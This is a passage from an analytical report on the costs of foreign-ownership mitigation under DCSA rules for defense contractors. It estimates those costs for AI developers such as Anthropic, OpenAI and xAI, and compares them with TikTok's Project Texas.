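Several of MITRE's interviewees doubted that the plan improves security much. Companies have to monitor and filter email from the parent, even though they already have controls that stop employees from sending out sensitive information. Some had to switch to Microsoft products to get the monitoring tools, and said those products often cost more than alternatives such as Slack. MITRE recommended letting companies spend the money on newer software that detects attempts to transfer technology.

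The objection is only partly convincing. Controls on outgoing information don't stop a parent from emailing a manager to demand a change in a classified program, and preventing such influence is one of the plan's purposes. Still, filtering every message from the parent seems a clumsy way to prevent it, since the parent could make the same demand by phone.

Most interviewees at mitigated companies also complained that the plan overlaps with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Department of Defense program that checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their networks. They called the parts it shares with CMMC Level 2 "completely duplicative". The companies document the same controls twice and go through two government reviews, while contractors without foreign owners document them once and go through one review. The interviewees wanted DCSA to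 accept a Level 2 certificate as proof of the shared controls and to review only matters the certificate doesn't cover, such as monitoring messages to and from the owner.

This would work well for firewalls, which do the same job against any intruder, but less well for remote administration, because the parent's technicians can still have valid passwords to a network that is secure against outsiders. The overlap also reduces the added cost of mitigation. A company that needs a Level 2 certificate anyway would have bought its firewalls no matter who owned it, so the agreement adds only the second set of paperwork and whatever extra monitoring DCSA requires.

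### Services shared with the owner

A company writes an affiliated operations plan to get approval for a service it shares with an affiliate. A briefing table published by NDIA, a defense industry association, shows that the plan can apply at any level of foreign ownership. Under an SCA or SSA, a company needs one only if it shares services with its affiliates, while DCSA's proxy template calls for one in every case.

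The Defense Security Service's *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, a guide for companies from 2016, defines these dealings very broadly. They include:

- payroll software that an affiliate supplies below the market price, since the affiliate could threaten to withdraw it;
- a yearly report to an affiliate on what the company pays its employees;
- accounting work that the company does for an affiliate;
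- health insurance from the same insurer that an affiliate uses;
- an accountant who also works part-time as an affiliate's treasurer.

The agency can approve many such arrangements, but its conditions may reduce the savings. If an affiliate helps with payroll or recruitment, the company may have to remove the names of cleared employees and details of their projects from everything it shares. If an affiliate helps with accounting, the company must keep control of its own books.

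Some functions are harder to share. An affiliate can help plan an internal audit, but the company's own auditors or an outside firm must carry it out. Even informal advice from the parent's lawyers counts as a shared service. The guide's suggestions include hiring a general counsel or having the security committee approve each legal consultation in advance. Advance approval would be slow if the company needs advice every week.

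The agency will not approve a shared service that gives an affiliate access to government customers' accounts and data, or one that would leave a company under a proxy agreement or voting trust too dependent on its owner. It might therefore accept a shared accounting department under an SSA but reject the same arrangement under a proxy agreement.

The company and its affiliates must sign statements accepting that the agency may immediately end an approved shared service after serious or repeated violations. Mondaq's *For Companies Operating Under Approved FOCI Mitigation Plans* warns that losing a service this way can be expensive and hurt the company's chances of winning new work. A cautious company might keep a replacement supplier ready, at some extra cost.

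MITRE found that an affiliated operations plan typically takes six months to write and finalize, and involves company leaders, affiliates and lawyers. The six months are elapsed time, not hours worked, so they can't be converted directly into a cost. MITRE's interviewees accepted that the plan is important, but found it repetitive because they had to describe the same security measures separately for each category of service. DCSA's template is of limited help because it needs heavy editing for each company, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

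Companies then have to wait for approval. MITRE puts the resulting delays at one to ten months, although one interviewee had waited over a year for any feedback on a company's supplements. Companies need DCSA's approval even to link their website to the parent's, hold a joint marketing event or use the parent's sales team to handle inquiries. They must also name each shared employee, and some of those employees change jobs or leave before DCSA replies.

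MITRE recommended creating a collection of standard measures that companies could copy into their plans, and granting approval by category of employee instead of by name. Both changes would save time without removing DCSA's control over sensitive work. As a company builds a good record, DCSA sometimes renegotiates the plan so that the company only has to report changes that used to need approval. New companies, which usually have the least money to spare, don't get that benefit.

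According to MITRE, established contractors can usually absorb the cost of consultants and lawyers for these plans in their overhead, but the same cost can keep a small company out of defense work. Interviewees also said that customers and prime contractors sometimes avoided their companies because of foreign ownership or the expected delays. Customers rarely admitted this, and they might have given the same vague explanation to a company that lost a contract on price, so the lost business is difficult to measure.

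### Premises and visits

A company under mitigation generally cannot share an address or location with its foreign parent or an affiliate. DCSA decides what counts as sharing, which may include having offices in the same building, on the same campus or in adjoining buildings. A company located near an affiliate has to submit a facilities location plan, and a company that already has a mitigation agreement needs approval before moving near an affiliate.

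The Defense Security Service's *Facilities location plan template* (2012) requires floor plans that show who occupies each space, how the company controls its entrances, and which areas it shares with affiliates, including parking lots, cafeterias and gyms. The company must have its own controlled space and justify being so close to the affiliate. Both companies must accept that the agency may require them to separate after serious violations.

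The company may need only new doors, locks and badge readers if DCSA approves the plan, but if DCSA refuses, it has to move, which could easily cost more than everything else in the agreement. A company that already has its own building, well away from any affiliate, pays nothing for physical separation.

Visit procedures apply under an SCA and all stricter agreements, and forbid unapproved meetings with affiliates. In an unforeseen emergency, the security committee can review and approve a visit afterwards. An SSA also has a category for routine business visits. According to DCSA, proxy agreements and voting trusts have no such category, so companies under them that often meet with affiliates probably spend more time on requests. Most of the cost is compliance staff time, which is already included in the staffing estimate.

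### Replacing a parent's email and business software

Suppose a US subsidiary with 100 employees and $50 million in revenue signs an SSA. It pays its European parent $100,000 a year to use the parent's email and its accounting, purchasing and payroll software. The parent's technicians run the servers and can open any mailbox or account. DCSA refuses to let this continue because the systems hold information about government contracts.

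The subsidiary first maps its network and lists the data it keeps on the parent's servers. It then opens new email accounts under its own administrator, copies the old messages and has the parent delete any that the parent should not keep. Replacing the business software takes longer because the subsidiary has to transfer its accounting and payroll records and check that the new system pays everyone correctly before it switches off the old one.

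Instead of looking directly into the subsidiary's accounts, the parent now gets a financial report in a format that the security committee has approved.

The table estimates what this would cost, using the Department of Defense's staff rate of $66.23 an hour and, again, an assumed $800 an hour for lawyers. The other prices and quantities are invented. The estimate excludes staff time for checking emails and logging contacts, which is part of the compliance staff's cost.

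| Item | At the start | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plans (300 staff hours and 60 lawyer hours) | $67,900 | None |
| Email and office software | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Business software | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Firewall and message monitoring | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Employees' time during the move (eight hours each) | $53,000 | None |
| One network administrator | None | $137,800 |
| Payments to the parent that end | None | −$100,000 |
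| **Total** | **about $341,000** | **about $161,000** |

Over the five years of the SSA, the subsidiary would spend about $1.14 million, or $229,000 a year on average. Writing the plans accounts for about 6% of this. Even if the lawyers took three times as long, complying with the plans would still cost several times as much as writing them.

The largest item is the administrator, at $689,000 over five years. If an existing employee could do half the job without neglecting other work, the total would fall to about $800,000. If the subsidiary needed the firewall and monitoring for a CMMC certificate anyway, the total would fall by $115,000. The subsidiary might also be able to keep using the parent's payroll software, if DCSA agreed that this part of the system held nothing sensitive.

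The payments to the parent matter just as much. If the parent had provided both systems for free, the subsidiary would have no payments to save, and its extra cost would rise to about $1.64 million. Part of that would be cost shifted from the parent, which would no longer have to support 100 users.

### When separation costs more than the directors

Paying three outside directors Leonardo DRS's basic cash fee would cost this subsidiary $330,000 a year, about $100,000 more than the average yearly cost of its new systems. Separation is therefore not the largest item for a company that has to replace only email and business software. If the parent had provided the systems for free, the two costs would be almost equal.

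Under a proxy agreement, the same subsidiary might also have to replace the parent's lawyers, accountants and human resources staff. If it hired one person for each function at the department's hourly rate and stopped paying the parent another $100,000 a year for these services, separation would cost about $542,000 a year, well above the $330,000 it would pay three proxy holders. The hourly rate is probably too low for a lawyer.

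Whether separation costs more than the directors depends mostly on how many people the company has to hire. Three directors' fees would pay for about 2.4 full-time posts at the department's rate, so a company that needs three or more new employees to replace its parent's services will probably spend more on separation. The five proxy holders at Leonardo DRS together received $1.45 million in 2025, enough to pay for 10 or 11 posts, or about 0.14% of the workforce. A company of that size that had relied on its owner for even one large function, such as payroll or computer support, would almost certainly spend more on replacing that function than on its proxy holders.

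Many companies never relied on their owner for shared services. A contractor that ran its own systems before a foreign group bought it can keep them. An investment fund usually has no payroll department or email service to share with the companies it owns, and the same is often true of a minority shareholder under an SCA. These companies still have to write the plans and monitor their communications, but their directors are likely to cost more than separation. Under a plain board resolution, both costs may be close to zero.

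Shared premises can reverse the result for any of them. Suppose the 100-person subsidiary has to leave an affiliate's building and rents 20,000 square feet elsewhere at $35 a square foot, or $700,000 a year. If another tenant takes over its old space, the extra cost is mostly the move itself. If the old lease has two years left and nobody takes it over, the subsidiary pays up to $1.4 million for empty offices, more than three outside directors would cost in four years. (These figures are also invented.)

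MITRE's findings don't show whether outside directors and security committees usually cost more than the plans, because it gives no dollar amount for either. It calls the directors and committees "expensive", while it describes the burden of the plans mainly as delay, duplicated work and legal help. Companies may also notice directors' fees more easily, because the fees are a separate payment, while the cost of separation is spread across the budgets for computers, staff and rent.

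DCSA probably has better evidence in its files. Under the Defense Security Service's 2016 instructions, a company that wants to share a service must state what it would cost to provide the service itself. These estimates might be somewhat high, since a company has a reason to make sharing look necessary, and they would leave out services that companies had already replaced. But DCSA could publish averages by type of service and company size without identifying anyone, which would give new applicants a much better idea of what separation might cost.

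## Whether investors in AI developers would trigger mitigation

An AI developer would have to pay for outside directors, a security committee and separate networks only if a foreign investor had enough power over the company to make these measures necessary. The largest developers have taken money from investors in Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Japan, but no public evidence shows that any of these investors can choose a director. If none can, these companies would probably need at most a board resolution. That conclusion is firmest for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish how it elects its board, and weakest for OpenAI, whose agreements with investors are still private.

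### Anthropic's foreign shareholders

GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, has the best-documented foreign stake in Anthropic. According to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), GIC first invested in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. It then helped lead two more rounds, at $380 billion and $965 billion, and invested more than $4.5 billion in total. *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026) puts its stake at about 1%, worth roughly $15 billion at the IPO price.

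The other state investors have not published the size of their stakes. The National (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, joined both later rounds. GIC's announcement (2026) lists MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, among the "significant investors" in the last round, but gives no amounts. Caproasia lists the Ontario Teachers' pension fund as an investor, and Qatar's sovereign fund joined the September 2025 round.

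None of them can have bought a large stake in the last two rounds, in which all investors together bought about 14% of the company. To get 5% in the last round alone, MGX would have had to pay about $48 billion. That round raised $65 billion from dozens of investors, but $15 billion of it came from earlier commitments, so MGX would have had to supply nearly all the new money.

In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Anthropic was then worth a small fraction of what it is now, so this stake might be larger than GIC's. The shares reportedly had no voting rights, and it isn't clear whether Mubadala still owns them. DCSA would have good reason to add together stakes that belong to the same government. Singapore owns both GIC and Temasek, and Mubadala co-founded MGX.

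Private foreign investors count too. The Scottish firm Baillie Gifford invested $1.5 billion, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional funding round in 2021. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies. One was TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Google, AMD and Broadcom paid about $13.5 billion of the total, so TSMC Partners paid at most about $12.5 billion, enough to buy about 0.8% of the company.

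### Who elects Anthropic's board

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Shareholders elect the rest, but a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and the ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four directors and the shareholders three.

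Foreign funds could therefore buy every Class A share and still lose every election, so several small foreign holders could not win a board seat at Anthropic by voting together. DCSA might have to consider that possibility at a company without such a dominant voter.

GIC has a very small share of Anthropic's shareholder vote. Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. If all their shares are Class N and all of GIC's are Class A, GIC has about 1.4% of the Class A shares and 0.7% of the shareholder vote. Its share of the vote would be slightly higher if other companies' non-voting shares were also excluded.

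Non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If a foreign fund bought Amazon's entire stake, it would have about 8% of the shareholder vote on the same assumptions. The fund still couldn't elect a director, but DCSA would probably look at it much more closely than at GIC.

The founders and trustees could cause more difficulty than the sovereign funds. A co-founder who isn't a US citizen would count as a foreign interest and would share control of the vote that fills three board seats. A trustee who isn't a US citizen would help choose the other four directors. One person probably couldn't decide either vote alone, unless the founders' agreement gives each of them a veto. But even influence over one seat can count, so DCSA would want to know the citizenship of every founder and trustee. Investors can't appoint trustees,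 because the existing trustees choose new ones.

Private companies often give investors board seats, or observer seats that let them attend meetings without voting. These rights usually end when a company goes public. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of the main backers, mentions board representation only for Spark Capital, an American venture firm. A foreign fund with an observer would be a borderline case, because the observer couldn't vote but might read the same papers as the directors.

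If the founders and trustees raise no concerns, Anthropic would probably need either no agreement or a board resolution naming GIC and perhaps a few other funds.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has a much larger foreign shareholder, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, which owned about 11% at the end of 2025. Later funding may have changed that share. MGX has also invested, but the size of its stake is not public.

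Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint the whole board of the business. SoftBank's 11% stake therefore doesn't by itself give it a seat, although a stake that size could sometimes elect a director at an ordinary company. A board resolution might be enough mitigation.

The conclusion about OpenAI is less certain than the one about Anthropic. OpenAI's draft IPO filing was still confidential in June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that the company might go public in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't check whether SoftBank has an observer, special access to information or a veto over certain decisions. If SoftBank had a right to even one board seat, OpenAI would probably need an SCA, and would then have to pay for an outside director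 and a security committee.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Qatar's sovereign fund and MGX had both invested in xAI before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, which left xAI's former investors with smaller stakes in a larger company. Suppose a fund owned 5% of xAI, and xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. The fund would then own 1% of SpaceX. (These percentages are invented.)

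SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed its shares in June 2026. Elon Musk, a US citizen, has most of the votes, so a fund with a small stake can't choose directors unless it has a separate agreement. SpaceX launches satellites for US intelligence agencies, so DCSA has presumably reviewed its owners already. xAI might need its own clearance for classified work, but DCSA would trace its ownership through SpaceX, which it already knows.

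| Developer | Known foreign investors | Disclosed size | Who chooses the board | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek, MGX, Qatar's fund, Ontario Teachers', TSMC Partners and others | GIC about 1%; most others undisclosed | The trust and the co-founders | None or a board resolution |
| OpenAI | SoftBank, MGX | SoftBank about 11% at the end of 2025; MGX undisclosed | The OpenAI foundation | Board resolution, or an SCA if SoftBank has a right to a seat |
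| xAI (SpaceX) | Qatar's fund, MGX | Undisclosed | Musk has most of the votes | None or a board resolution |

The last column assumes that no foreign investor has undisclosed rights over management. It also leaves out loans and contracts, which DCSA considers along with shares.

### Influence through money and contracts

Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Some of its suppliers also help finance it. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw the money, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier with such rights might have more influence than a 1% shareholder. But most of these suppliers are American, so DCSA would not treat their influence as foreign.

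TSMC is an exception because its factories make many of the advanced chips that AI developers use. A threat to delay those chips would be far more serious than anything it could do with non-voting shares. But this dependence existed before TSMC Partners invested, and many other US defense contractors share it, so DCSA seems unlikely to require a mitigation agreement from one developer because of it.

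Investors' influence over OpenAI is harder to judge in the case of its data centers. SoftBank and MGX were founding investors in Stargate, the venture set up to build them. An investor that can slow down construction has some power over OpenAI even without a seat on its board. How much power it has depends on whether OpenAI could replace the money and whether the contracts let a partner stop a project. DCSA can ask a company to change or end contracts like these. That might remove the need for an outside director, but it could be much more expensive.

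Foreign revenue matters less if it comes from many customers. A developer with thousands of business customers abroad can ignore any one customer's threat to leave. If a foreign government bought a tenth of everything the developer sold, losing that contract could force the developer to cut staff or delay a model, and DCSA would have to consider whether that government could influence the developer by threatening to cancel.

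### What is known about clearances

Little public information is available about which AI developers hold facility clearances. The NISPOM bars companies from using a clearance for advertising, so a developer that hasn't mentioned a clearance may still have one.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic also offers models for government customers who work with classified information. But running a model on a classified network doesn't necessarily require a clearance for every part of the developer. A cleared cloud company can host the model, and the developer may need only a small group of cleared engineers to maintain it. Because the clearance belongs to a company, a developer could also put this work in a separate subsidiary, although DCSA would still examine the parent.

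Anthropic's biggest obstacle to defense work in 2026 was being labeled a supply-chain risk, which was unrelated to its foreign investors. The department applied the label after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. AllMind reports that a court ruled against the label in August. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still listed the Pentagon among its risks in its October filing. Because Anthropic would need a sponsor for a clearance, a poor relationship with the department could matter more than GIC's 1%.

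### Unclassified sales under the proposed rule

The rule proposed in May 2026 would make foreign ownership relevant to some AI sales that involve no classified information. Whether it covers a sale would depend largely on how the department buys the product.

An ordinary chatbot subscription would probably count as a commercial service, which is exempt unless a senior official overrides the exemption. AI services seem more likely to lose the exemption than most commercial products, because users may give them large amounts of internal data. A model that the developer adapts for a military planning office might not qualify for the exemption.

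It is less clear whether the proposal would cover the $200 million agreements. At least some were prototype agreements, which the department can sign outside its normal purchasing rules. The proposal would add its requirements to those normal rules, so it might not cover a prototype agreement but could cover a later production contract for the same system.

A developer could also come under the rule as a supplier to another contractor, even several levels down the supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts* (2026). If a defense software company paid Anthropic $6 million for a custom model, Anthropic might have to file an SF 328 despite having no contract with the department.

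For Anthropic, most of the work would be listing its foreign investors and keeping the list up to date. Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) explains that a contractor would have three business days to report a change that might put it under FOCI. Anthropic's shares trade every day, so it would need a way to separate important changes from ordinary trading. US securities law helps with large voting stakes, because anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed voting class has to disclose it. But that requirement doesn't cover non-voting shares or smaller voting stakes, such as a fund's 1%.

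If the department decided that a state fund's passive 1% holding posed a risk, a promise to keep sensitive information from the fund would probably be enough.

### What state control looks like

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, shows how different a controlling sovereign stake is. Mubadala already owned the company when it took over IBM's chip plants in 2015, including ones that supplied the US military, and still had more than 80% of the shares years after GlobalFoundries listed in 2021. That is enough to elect the whole board, so the company would need an SSA, a proxy agreement or a voting trust if it wanted a clearance. An SSA would be difficult for the most sensitive work because state-controlled contractors need an extra waiver.

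Mubadala's control of GlobalFoundries hasn't stopped the government from buying sensitive products from the company. In 2023 the Department of Defense signed a ten-year agreement, worth up to $3.1 billion, to buy chips that GlobalFoundries makes in the United States. This suggests that a Gulf state's 1% stake in an AI developer would not by itself prevent a contract, though chips and AI models carry different risks.

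The filings of Leonardo DRS give more detail about how mitigation works when a foreign state is among the owners. DCSA looks at who controls each company in the ownership chain. Leonardo owns 71.3% of the US company, Leonardo DRS, and clearly controls it. The Italian state has 30% of the votes in Leonardo and may control it if the other votes are spread among many shareholders. The state could therefore control Leonardo DRS even though its indirect interest, found by multiplying the two percentages, is about 21%.

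Leonardo DRS would probably need an SSA or a proxy agreement even if Leonardo were entirely private, because a foreign company owns most of its shares. The state's role makes the proxy agreement more attractive, because Leonardo DRS would not need the waiver under that arrangement.

By the same method, GIC's stake in Anthropic looks like weak grounds for mitigation. The Singaporean government owns all of GIC, but GIC owns only about 1% of Anthropic and can't choose Anthropic's directors. GIC would need another source of power, such as a veto in a private contract, for its position to be at all like Leonardo's.

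### Can a passive investor still have influence?

Foreign ownership rules are about who can direct a company or get its secrets, and a shareholder can make a great deal of money without doing either. Some critics object to these investments even if the investors have no votes. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI while Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of the company. That is a reasonable charge of inconsistency, and the monarchy will profit if Anthropic succeeds, but the rules are not about profit alone.

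A stronger objection is that a company may try to please an investor because it hopes for more money later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo to staff that the prospect of investment in future rounds could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but he thought Anthropic could take purely financial investments and refuse other demands. His admission is useful evidence because the company has an interest in appearing independent.

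A GIC executive quoted in *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026) described investing in a company throughout its life, and said GIC also uses its global network to help Anthropic expand. This is normal for a large investor and gives it no formal power. Still, "passive" isn't quite the right word for a fund that invests three times in less than a year and helps the company find business. Its staff probably speak to Anthropic's managers more often than an ordinary shareholder does.

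Anthropic's stock market listing has weakened this kind of leverage for now. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, well above the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026. GIC's total investment before the listing was about 4% of the expected proceeds, and Anthropic could find the money elsewhere if GIC refused to invest again. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a count of at least 95 investors that had backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company depends on a single fund.

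That could change, because $117 billion covers only about an eighth of Anthropic's long-term commitments. If its revenue fell short of expectations and other investors lost interest, a sovereign fund willing to provide $50 billion could ask for a great deal in return. OpenAI may be closer to that position, since SoftBank is both a large shareholder and a partner in its data centers.

An outside director would be of limited use against this kind of pressure. The director could stop a fund's representative from seeing classified work, but couldn't replace the fund's money if it withdrew. Requiring developers to tell DCSA about any side agreements with state investors, and any promises of future funding from them, would help more. DCSA could then see how much a company depended on one government before deciding that the government's small stake was harmless.

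## Estimating the cost for an AI developer

If Anthropic needed only a board resolution, mitigation would probably cost it less than $400,000 a year. A proxy agreement over the whole company could cost nearly $70 million a year, or about 0.2% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. No AI developer has published its mitigation costs, so these estimates combine a few disclosed and official figures with many assumptions.

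### The formula and its inputs

The yearly cost has four parts:

yearly cost = directors × (pay + insurance) + added staff × cost per employee + separation + counsel and audit

"Directors" means the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees that the agreement adds. The company also pays once, at the start, for the application, the negotiations, the first version of each plan and any new systems.

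| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per director | $110,000 | $330,000 | Disclosed |
| Insurance per director | $10,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Directors under an SCA | 1 | 2 | Official |
| Directors under an SSA or proxy agreement | 3 | 5 | Official (low), disclosed (high) |
| One employee for a year, with overhead | $138,000 | $300,000 | Official (low), assumed (high) |
| One hour of a lawyer's time | $800 | $800 | Assumed |
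| Number of added staff, separation, audits, most set-up costs | Varies | Varies | Assumed |

The low figure for pay is the basic cash fee at Leonardo DRS, and the high figure is the most any of its outside board members received in 2025. The low figure for staff uses the Department of Defense's hourly rate, but an AI developer would probably have to pay much more.

All the results are gross costs, before the company recovers anything through contract prices. The staff cost estimates may be too high for the largest developers, which already pay for some of the same work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

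The developers' existing security experts would be less help in filling the board seats. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Because he already sits on the board, the rule against previous involvement with the company would disqualify him as an outside director, even though his background seems ideal. The rule would probably also disqualify the former senator and the former CIA deputy director on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

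### Four scenarios

The cheapest scenario is a board resolution for passive shareholders, which is the most that Anthropic seems likely to need. At the low end, staff spend 138 hours on the SF 328, and a lawyer spends ten hours drafting the resolution and ten hours a year on the certification. At the high end, the form takes 300 hours, half of them by lawyers, and drafting the resolution takes another 100. The company also employs one person to track foreign shareholders and uses 100 hours of legal advice a year.

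In the next scenario, one foreign fund gets a board seat and the developer signs an SCA. The fund probably doesn't run the developer's payroll or email, so the developer has little to separate. It still has to monitor its communications with the fund, write the plans and staff a security committee. The estimate is one to eight extra employees. Eight is slightly more than the labor estimate for a company of 7,000 people, and probably too many if the fund's staff rarely visit.

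A new seat for a fund could also end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority on Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors chosen by the trust, now four of the seven, must be a majority. If shareholders elected the fund's representative to an eighth seat, the board would be split four to four. The trust could restore its majority by choosing the outside director, which would give it five of nine seats. Anthropic would then pay for one outside director and keep its structure, provided DCSA approved the trust's choice.

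The other two scenarios assume that a foreign investor effectively controls the developer. No public evidence suggests this is true of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, but it could be true of a smaller company that a foreign group buys.

Such a developer might put its classified work in a separate subsidiary under an SSA or proxy agreement. At the low end, mitigation would cost about as much as it did for the 100-person subsidiary that replaced its parent's email and business software. The high end costs much more because the subsidiary must be separated from the company that makes its models. The subsidiary might license a model from the developer under an ordinary commercial contract, but it would still need its own engineers to install, test and maintain it, and the estimate allows for 40.

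A proxy agreement would make this arrangement harder, because the subsidiary has to be a viable business without its owner. A company whose only product is its parent's model might not qualify unless the license gave it secure long-term rights. DCSA could be more flexible under an SSA. The estimate excludes the classified servers under either agreement, since a developer with only American owners would need them too.

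In the last scenario, the whole developer, with an assumed 7,000 employees, comes under a proxy agreement and adds 8 to 40 compliance staff. The low estimate for separation applies if the owner is an investment fund and the developer only has to monitor messages. The high estimate applies if the owner is a foreign technology group that manages purchasing, legal work and data centers for the developer. Replacing those services takes 150 people and $5 million a year in software and other costs.

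| Cost | Board resolution | SCA | Cleared subsidiary | Proxy agreement over whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | None | $120,000 to $760,000 | $360,000 to $1.9 million | $360,000 to $1.9 million |
| Added staff | $0 to $300,000 | $138,000 to $2.4 million | $138,000 to $2.4 million | $1.1 million to $12 million |
| Separation | None | $50,000 to $1 million | $161,000 to $12 million | $1 million to $50 million |
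| Counsel and audit | $8,000 to $80,000 | $80,000 to $800,000 | $80,000 to $1.5 million | $800,000 to $5 million |
| **Yearly total** | **$8,000 to $380,000** | **$388,000 to $5 million** | **$739,000 to $17.8 million** | **$3.3 million to $68.9 million** |
| One-time set-up | $17,000 to $210,000 | $128,000 to $2 million | $401,000 to $10 million | $2 million to $50 million |

Directors' pay, the best-documented input, has little effect on the highest totals. Under an SCA, doubling the pay of the developer's two outside directors would raise the high total by $660,000, or 13%. Doubling the cost of each added employee would raise it by $2.4 million, or 48%. Better information about staffing would therefore improve the estimate more than additional data on directors' fees.

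### Comparing the totals with revenue

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. That is about $33 billion in nine months. The highest yearly total for each scenario comes to the following shares of that amount:

- board resolution: 0.001%;
- SCA: 0.015%;
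- cleared subsidiary: 0.05%;
- proxy agreement over the whole company: 0.2%.

Even with the $50 million set-up cost, the most expensive scenario would cost less than 0.4% of revenue in its first year. These percentages slightly overstate the burden because they compare a full year of costs with nine months of revenue. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $68.9 million in revenue about every nine hours.

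However, revenue doesn't show whether a company has money to spare. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss in that quarter. Still, an SCA would add very little to the expenses of a company that spends billions of dollars every month.

The developer could instead compare these costs with its classified revenue alone. Suppose it earned the full $200 million available under its 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense over two years, and all of that work required a clearance. An SCA would then cost at most 5% of the yearly revenue, and a cleared subsidiary up to 18%. A proxy agreement over the whole company could cost 69%, so the developer might decide that the work wasn't worth it.

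A small developer could find even an SCA expensive. The lowest estimate, $388,000 a year, is nearly 2% of revenue for a startup that earns $20 million a year. The startup would also have to pay the set-up costs, perhaps long before its first classified contract.

### TikTok's separation program

Separation can cost far more than in any of these scenarios if a foreign company builds and runs the product. The best-known example is Project Texas, TikTok's program to keep its US users' data away from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance.

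*Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) reported TikTok's own estimate of $1.5 billion to set the program up and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run it. Over five years, that would total $5 billion to $6.5 billion, or 13 to 16 times the cost of the most expensive proxy agreement in the table. The yearly running cost alone would be 2% to 3% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue.

The estimate comes from a private briefing that TikTok gave while trying to avoid a ban, so the company had a reason to make its commitment look large. The article also disclosed that a research center Perault directed had received money from TikTok. But later reporting supports the general scale. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* put spending by TikTok and the cloud company Oracle at "billions of dollars" over several years.

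The money paid for a second version of much of TikTok's US business. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, took over the staff who handled US users' data, worked on the software or moderated videos. It had its own engineers, lawyers, human resources department and security teams. By January 2023, about half of TikTok's US employees had moved there. All of them had to be US citizens or green card holders. When TikTok added staff worldwide, it would often have to hire someone for the same job in the subsidiary.

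TikTok also had to change how the app ran. Oracle hosted the US platform and monitored the data that entered and left it. Under the plan, Oracle and an outside inspector would examine all of TikTok's code, and no software could run until Oracle had approved it with a digital signature. The plan also included separate audits of cybersecurity, data deletion and overall compliance.

The subsidiary was to have an independent board, much like a company under a proxy agreement. Five directors at the highest rate in the formula would cost $1.9 million, less than 0.3% of the program's yearly budget. Most of the money presumably went to engineers, moderators, computing and code reviews for a service that, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), had about 170 million monthly users in the United States.

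The program came from a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It did not come from a facility clearance, because the dispute was about personal data and the videos people saw, not classified work. In 2019, CFIUS began asking about ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, a video app that ByteDance had merged into TikTok. In August 2020, CFIUS concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the security risks, and the president ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok in the United States.

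TikTok had a reason to spend much more than a cleared contractor would, because it could lose its whole American business if it failed to satisfy CFIUS. A contractor that dislikes DCSA's terms can give up its classified contracts and keep the rest of its business.

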